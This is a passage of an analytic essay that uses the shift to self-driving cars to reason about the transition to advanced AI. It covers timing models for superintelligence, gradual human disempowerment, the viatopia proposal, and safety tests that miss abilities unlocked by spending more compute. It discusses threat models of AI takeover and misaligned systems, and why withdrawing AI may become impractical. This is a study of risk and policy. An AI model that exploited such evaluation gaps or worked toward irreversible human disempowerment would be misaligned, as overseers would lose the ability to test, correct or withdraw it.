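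In 1998 René Kemp, Johan Schot and Remco Hoogma proposed that governments create such niches deliberately, for example for cleaner transport. The government protects a promising technology from full competition while its makers and users learn what works. The protection has to be temporary, and the plan includes removing it in a controlled way.

However, a design also adapts to the conditions that protect it. Paddle wheels worked well for steamships on calm rivers, but on the open sea a rolling ship could lift one wheel out of the water and push the other too deep. Ocean steamships eventually needed the screw propeller, which stays under water. Success on rivers was evidence that steam worked, but it was little evidence of whether paddle wheels would suit the Atlantic.

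A reserved lane could have the same effect on cars. Engineers who collect millions of miles of data there will improve how their cars follow other automated cars, but learn almost nothing about human drivers who cut in. The cars would perform better on measures taken in the lane while becoming no safer, or even less safe, outside it. The jointly trained kitchen agents, which usually failed with partners they hadn't trained with, are an extreme case of this problem.

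A government can reduce this risk by choosing which conditions the niche protects the cars from. Waymo's early service areas limited the weather and streets its cars had to handle, but not the human drivers, so the cars learned to drive among people from the start. If a niche excludes human drivers, as a reserved lane does, the permit could require regular tests in mixed traffic, and the company could lose access to the lane if its cars did worse on those tests each year. The permit could also set an end date for the lane, because otherwise companies that have built cars for it will lobby to keep it.

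| Strategy | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve lanes or districts | Close-following cars meet human drivers | Less space for everyone else; dangerous merging; designs that depend on the lane | Many simulations of traffic flow, fewer of safety; results depend heavily on the automated share |
| Hurry through the middle shares | A long period of higher risk | Early scrapping of cars; less time to find faults | Sweden's 1967 change, a weak parallel; otherwise only models |
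| Cap numbers or charge fees | Many cars failing at once; empty cars in traffic | Fewer crashes prevented if the cars are safer than people | San Francisco's power cut shows the danger; no test of a cap as a remedy |
| Permit in stages | Faults that appear only in real traffic | Delay; needs good crash and mileage data | Waymo's record and California's freeway ban; US reporting is too weak to judge most companies |
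| Design for a permanent mixture | An end state that never arrives | Loss of very short gaps and junctions without lights | Waymo's low crash rate at very low automated shares; untested at higher ones |

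## How far do these lessons carry to the wider transition to advanced AI?

Writers on the long-term future also have to choose between hurrying and waiting when they ask how humanity can get safely from today's AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in every field. They do not base their arguments on traffic, so the comparison with roads is an inference, and parts of it hold up much better than others.

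### State risks and step risks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of danger in *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows the longer that condition lasts. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2100 than by 2050. A step risk comes from a single change, such as switching on a new kind of machine. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this a transition risk, according to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*.

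If the yearly chance of a disaster is *r*, the chance that it happens within *T* years is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*T*

If the annual risk *r* is 0.5%, the chance of disaster is 4.9% over 10 years and 22% over 50. Suppose a single step would end this risk but has a 10% chance of causing the disaster. Taking the step is safer than staying put for more than about 21 years. If the step is equally risky whenever it is taken, delaying it only adds to the total risk.

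People usually want to wait because they hope to make the step safer. Suppose it would have a 20% risk today, and each year of research removes a tenth of the risk that remains:

| Years of waiting | Risk while waiting | Risk of the step | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 11.8% | 14.0% |
| 14 | 6.8% | 4.6% | 11.0% |
| 30 | 14.0% | 0.8% | 14.7% |
| 40 | 18.2% | 0.3% | 18.4% |

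The best time to take the step is after about 14 years. By then, another year of research would raise the chance of success by about 0.5%, which just offsets another year of danger. Waiting more than about 44 years makes the total risk higher than not waiting at all.

While self-driving cars share the roads with human drivers, some risks build up over time and others come from single changes. A car that is dangerous around human drivers causes extra crashes every year, so its total harm grows the longer this period lasts. Removing a city's traffic lights is a single change. So, on a smaller scale, is each software update to a fleet, such as the August 2025 release that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses.

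Moving faster through a transition reduces only the risks that depend on how long it lasts. It does not reduce the risk from each step, and many small risks can add up to a large one. Suppose a transition takes 120 software releases, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster. The total risk is about 11%, whether the releases take ten years or five. If hurrying doubles the risk of each release, the total rises to about 21%.

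### How long to wait for superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient immediately, but the disease will do so eventually. Bostrom supposes that people now have 40 years left to live on average, and that superintelligence could cure ageing and extend this to 1,400. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

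(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. When Bostrom accounts for safety research, the best delay is usually less than ten years. The case for an early launch is stronger when this research is either very fast, because the risk soon drops, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. For many settings of the model, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

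The result depends heavily on what one counts as the harm of waiting. Bostrom counts the ordinary deaths of people alive today, which means a yearly risk of about 2.5% for someone with 40 years left to live. Using 2.5% instead of 0.5% in the earlier example cuts the best delay from 14 years to a few months. The paper deliberately leaves out future generations. Bostrom notes that counting them too can make even a very long delay worthwhile if the delay makes extinction less likely.

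In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom interprets *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly an argument for rushing and calls that position "abhorrent". A critic on the forum LessWrong objects that the paper's calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and expects people to quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replies that the paper examines one part of a fuller moral view and gives no final verdict.

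The model also leaves out most of the mixed period, when AI systems and people run the economy together, because it treats the launch of superintelligence as a single event. Bostrom accepts that real deployment may be gradual but expects the main points to carry over. That seems right for the trade-off between waiting and safety research. But the mixed period could weaken the case for waiting if half-automated institutions are dangerous, or strengthen it if people learn from them how to make later systems safer.

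### Institutions that depend on people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a danger that does not depend on a single launch. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work.

In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. States that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

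If AI does most of this work, the institutions lose a reason to look after people, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner wants. A company that keeps people in charge may lose customers to one that doesn't. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then depend for money on a state that no longer depended on their taxes.

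These institutions have the opposite weakness to an end-state design, because they serve people reliably only while most workers are people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this dependence is hard to notice because nobody has seen the institutions run without human workers.

The harm also comes at a different time. An end-state car causes extra crashes early and saves lives later. In a simplified scenario from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise in the early years of automation and then collapse before machines can do every task. A government that watched only wages would have little warning of the collapse.

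*Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that in the mixed period, people will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI systems. If these teams are more efficient, they could replace people who work without AI, even if the teams' work reflects their members' own values less well. A newspaper, for example, might have a human editor for every article and still publish mostly what the assistant suggested. Counting automated jobs would miss this change, much as counting driverless cars misses drivers who have stopped watching a Level 2 system.

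### Replies to the gradual account

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes in reply, argues that the convincing versions of this story fall into two groups. Some depend on misalignment, where AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. In the others, a small group of people ends up with most of the power, so some humans still have control. If machines do all the work but own nothing, the income goes to whoever owns the machines. Heads of government and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and they are few enough to reach an agreement.

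The notes estimate that universal disempowerment without misalignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by misaligned AI. The figure is a guess, but the reasoning behind it is a good objection to the claim that everybody would lose power. It is less reassuring for people who own little, because the notes accept that states would have less reason to serve citizens whose work they no longer needed. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether the people at the top would lose control too.

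Legal ownership also doesn't guarantee control. The British government collects taxes in the king's name, but he has no say in how it spends them. British monarchs lost control of spending largely through civil war and revolution, though, which suggests that such changes seldom happen peacefully.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes this a general criticism of gradual scenarios, in which every effect reinforces the trend towards AI control and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička argues that people will interpret what is happening, organise and resist, and that their resistance could slow, split or reverse the trend.

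Experience with driverless cars gives this some support. California's freeway ban and the rejection of the robotaxi bill in Washington, DC came while they were still a tiny share of traffic. But resistance does not necessarily make a transition safer. Jedlička expects that fear or hope about advanced AI could itself cause major social upheaval, possibly before the technology arrives.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also replies that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, because people would understand it much better once it had begun and could use AI to help solve it. That depends on how fast the change comes and whether people can still reverse it by the time they understand it.

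### Aiming for a good intermediate condition

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a different target in *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to superintelligence. He argues that nobody knows what the ideal final society looks like, and that many of the utopias earlier generations were confident about now look dreadful. He also argues that solving urgent problems one at a time is not enough, because advanced AI will bring many large problems at once and somebody has to decide which come first.

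MacAskill suggests aiming for "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society can find its way to a very good future. Such a society might have great wealth, a very low risk of catastrophe, ways to avoid war and good methods for making decisions together. It would also keep many options open. MacAskill compares this approach to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before they know where they are going.

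The newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. By "best feasible", MacAskill means an outcome at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

This definition allows considerable danger. Suppose a society has a 60% chance of reaching the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction, valued at zero. Its expected value is 60% of the best, so it would count as a viatopia. MacAskill does include a very low risk of catastrophe in his informal list. Anyone who wants the intermediate period to be safe for the people living through it should probably make that a separate requirement.

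Some readers doubt that the proposal is practical. One newsletter reader objects that there is no "we" able to agree on a direction, since most people cannot or will not have that discussion. Charbel-Raphael argues more mildly that shared values usually come from history rather than design, but cites the United Nations Charter as evidence that countries can sometimes agree on common principles. Charbel-Raphael would combine viatopia with local experiments and a budget for urgent problems.

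In a comment on *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, another reader suggests that markets might be enough if governments prevented monopolies and taxed harmful side effects. A second commenter replies that redistribution would also be needed, because an efficient market can leave billions of people poor, and the first agrees. Kulveit and colleagues' worry about people who depend on the state for their income applies to markets with redistribution too.

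The first commenter also asks when aiming for viatopia would lead to different choices than solving problems one by one. City streets might be an example. If a city removes the traffic lights at each junction once enough of the local cars can cross without them, each removal saves time, but eventually the city can no longer accommodate human drivers. A planner who wanted to keep options open would accept some delay and leave lights on the main routes. This resembles Andrew Miller's advice to plan for a permanent mix of human-driven and self-driving cars, although Miller expects the mix to last, while MacAskill wants time to choose what comes next.

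### What carries over from traffic

The lesson that applies most widely is to check what a system assumes about the people and systems it deals with. The jointly trained kitchen agents failed with strangers, so the problem is not limited to vehicles. An AI system that negotiates contracts well with other AI systems could fail with a small business owner who replies once a day and sometimes forgets attachments.

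The risk of relying on humans as a fallback probably carries over as well. Bainbridge warned that operators lose their skills after a machine takes over. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss to start earlier, because companies and workers stop investing in skills they think AI will soon replace. A tax official might then have the legal right to overrule an AI system but not enough experience to know when it was wrong.

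The San Francisco power cut also suggests that if thousands of offices use the same model and it fails, they will all need experienced staff on the same day. An office with enough people for its normal rate of errors could be overwhelmed, as Waymo's remote staff were. Unlike a stalled car, an office that processes benefit payments cannot wait for an answer without harming the people who need the money.

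The wider transition to advanced AI only partly shares the pattern of late benefits. The medical advances that Bostrom hopes for come after superintelligence, so people might have to accept years of danger first. But many benefits of AI come early, and Kulveit and colleagues fear harm that comes later. Bad early results, such as extra crashes, and good ones, such as rising wages, are therefore both weak evidence about how safe full automation would be.

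### Where the comparison breaks down

Road safety researchers could compare Waymo's cars with human drivers because they can learn from many small accidents. But a disaster that ends civilisation can happen only once. Researchers would need about 600 years without one, under unchanged conditions, to show with 95% confidence that its yearly probability was below 0.5%.

Researchers can still measure warning signs. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of large companies' major decisions that AI makes, and how much popular culture people still create. These measures would serve the same purpose as near-collisions in traffic simulations, and the results could likewise depend on where researchers set the threshold. Nobody knows how large AI's share of corporate decisions could get before it became dangerous, and the answer might depend on which decisions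 AI was making.

Replacing a country's cars can also take decades, so regulators have time to collect data and revise the rules. AI software can spread much faster because it doesn't need a new fleet.

Safety tests can also miss some of an AI system's abilities. James Tillman, writing for Forethought (2026), describes models whose performance keeps improving when they use far more computing power on a task than they did in training. Earlier reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 apparently stopped improving near the amount used in training. AI companies began to overcome this limit only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. Tillman expects the most impressive abilities to advance faster as a result, and safety testers to find it much harder to rule out dangerous ones.

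What an AI model can do may depend on how much computing is spent on a task, which weakens the case for relying on permission granted in stages. Suppose a tester spends $100 on computing for each task and finds that a model cannot break into a secure network. A customer who spends $1 million might find that the same model can. A road regulator would have the same problem if cars could drive ten times as fast after the test as during it.

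Even if AI's abilities improve faster, some institutions may change more slowly than others. Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds under different political systems. The same could be true of professions, with programming automated within a few years while courts keep human judges for decades. Experience from the roads would be more useful for courts than for programming, because courts would have time to compare results before each new step.

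Road engineers also know roughly what their end state looks like. They can set the automated share in a simulation to 100% and see how the cars behave. Nobody can do that for a society with superintelligence, because nobody knows what such systems would be like or what people would still do. An AI company therefore cannot test a claim that its system will be safe "once everything is automated". This gives even people who doubt the rest of the proposal a practical reason to agree with MacAskill about not designing for one final condition.

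The most important difference may be that a government can take cars off the road, as California did on its freeways. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful human influence and any realistic means of restoring it. By that definition, people who hand over many decisions are not permanently disempowered as long as they can take those decisions back.

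Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could always withdraw AI systems. Any country or company that did so would fall behind competitors that kept theirs, and withdrawal might disrupt services that the systems had come to run. A milder version of this could happen on roads. A city can suspend a few hundred robotaxis in an evening, but if four-fifths of its cars were automated and many residents had never learned to drive, a suspension would leave people unable to reach work or hospital. The option to withdraw is therefore most useful early in a transition, when people have the least evidence about whether to use it.
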